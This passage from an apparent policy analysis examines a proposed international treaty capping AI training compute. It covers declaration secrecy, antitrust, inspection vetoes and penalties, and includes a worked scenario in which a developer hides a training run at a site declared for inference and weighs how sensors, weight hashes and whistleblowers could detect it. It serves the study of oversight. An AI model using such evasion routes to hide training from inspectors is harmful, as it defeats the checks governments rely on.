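Security officials might want to classify the whole file, because a list of sites could help a saboteur and a description of an unfixed weakness could help a hacker. The risk of hacking justifies withholding the description until the developer has fixed the weakness. The risk of sabotage is a weaker reason to hide the largest sites, which are already visible in satellite images. Classification could also prevent Alder's foreign engineers from reading a file about their own work. And if everything is classified, outsiders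 cannot tell whether officials are protecting a secret or covering up a mistake.

Advocates of publication could reply that the people who bear the risks of AI should be able to judge whether the treaty works. More readers might also catch more problems, since outside researchers have found AI incidents before the companies disclosed them. This argument is stronger for test results and incidents than for chip numbers, because a researcher cannot confirm a national total by reading it. Full publication would also give Alder's data to countries that had declared nothing in return.

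The government could at least publish a list of the items it withheld, giving the type of information and the reason for each, much as California requires of developers that redact their safety documents. If Alder claimed secrecy for 40 of 50 items and Birch for only ten, journalists and legislators could ask why.

### Why would Alder cooperate?

Alder would probably prefer to declare nothing. It might still support the treaty if its Chinese rivals had to submit to the same checks, since it has no good way to check for itself whether they are staying below the limit. A developer in a country outside the treaty would not have to make declarations or submit to checks. The draft by Scher and colleagues tries to close this gap by having members normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. If Alder moved to a non-member country to escape its duties, it would struggle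 to buy chips.

Even when all companies have the same duties, the company with the best methods has the most to lose from a leak. The government could promise to compensate Alder if a secret escaped through the treaty, without making Alder prove which official was responsible. Scher and colleagues discuss compensation only for chips, suggesting that the American government could use its constitutional power to take private property, with payment, when it moves chips into monitored sites. Developers would want a similar promise for their information.

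Alder would also want a rule that kept its incident reports out of court. The rule should not excuse Alder from paying for harm its model caused, or the treaty would reward carelessness.

Alder and Birch could also break competition law by sharing their plans for capacity or releases with each other, or by agreeing to slow down. They should file their declarations separately, and the authority must not show either company the other's file. They would still need to discuss shared technical standards, such as how to hash a checkpoint. American companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a joint plan, and the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. The treaty and a statute should set the limit on training, because companies are much safer obeying a law than negotiating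 a limit among themselves.

### If Alder's declaration is false

Suppose Alder secretly continues the training after July at a second site, where it has told the authority that 110,000 chips are answering customers' questions. These chips perform 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations over another 150 days at the same efficiency. This brings the training run's total to 1.05 × 10²⁷, 5% above the limit.

The random re-runs cover only declared work, so they would miss this. Sensors on the second site's power supply might detect that the chips were training a model. If Alder released the model, inspectors could find that its weights did not match the hash of the last declared checkpoint. But if Alder used the model only internally, detection might depend on an employee willing to report it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would cancel any nondisclosure agreement that prevented such a report, and treaty members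 would offer the employee asylum.

Under the draft, if China raised a concern, the United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the council that governs the treaty then ordered an inspection, inspectors could enter the site within 24 hours. Even if the process took a week, Alder would complete less than 5% of the hidden training in that time. Alder could destroy evidence, though, so the treaty should require it to preserve its records from the moment China raised its concern.

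A veto would be a bigger problem than the delay. Every member of the council has to approve an inspection, and the first two members are the United States and China, so the American government could block an inspection of Alder. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a requested inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes against it, but that rule cannot help a council with only two members. Two rivals would do better to allow each other a fixed number of inspections a year that the host may not refuse. The draft already caps inspections at 20 a year in each country, and that cap could become the quota.

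If the inspectors confirmed the hidden run, the penalty should depend on who had lied. If Alder had deceived its own government, American officials could correct the declaration, fine the company, prosecute the managers who signed the false report and forbid further large runs. If the government had known, China would need a remedy against the United States itself. The draft provides for sanctions, extra monitoring and the surrender of hardware. It also allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort to stop the development of superintelligence.

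Scher and colleagues would have the parties assume that any unauthorised run above the draft's limits was aimed at superintelligence. A developer that miscounted slightly could therefore fall under the same article as one that built a secret data centre, although any forceful response would have to be necessary and proportionate. It would be safer to give developers a short period to correct an honest mistake without penalty.

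None of these penalties would get rid of the model. Alder could delete the weights in front of the inspectors, but nobody could be sure it had not kept a copy. The treaty could ban the model from all monitored chips, which would at least make it hard for Alder to offer the model to millions of customers.

### If China leaks Alder's file

Now suppose Alder is honest, and the tier 3 file goes straight to Beijing because the two governments could not agree on a secretariat. In April, a Chinese official tells a local developer about Alder's sites and dates. The developer brings its own launch forward to September, a month before Alder's.

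Alder would lose some sales, but the developer would not learn how large the model was, how Alder trained it or how efficiently Alder's chips ran. Alder could also make the leaked dates less useful by changing its launch. The damage could be much worse if the official had received Alder's training code.

The United States might never notice the leak, since an access log would record only that an authorised official had opened the file. If it complained under the draft by Scher and colleagues, China could use its place on the council to block a finding against itself. The draft makes exposing a whistleblower's identity a violation, but its confidentiality articles have no equivalent rule for a company's secrets.

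Alder would therefore depend mostly on American remedies. Congress could let it claim compensation on strong circumstantial evidence, and the Treasury could impose sanctions on the Chinese developer. Either could be a mistake, because the developer might have done nothing wrong. The American authority could also require Chinese officials to read later tier 3 files at the American embassy, which would be safer than stopping all declarations and probably losing China's in return.
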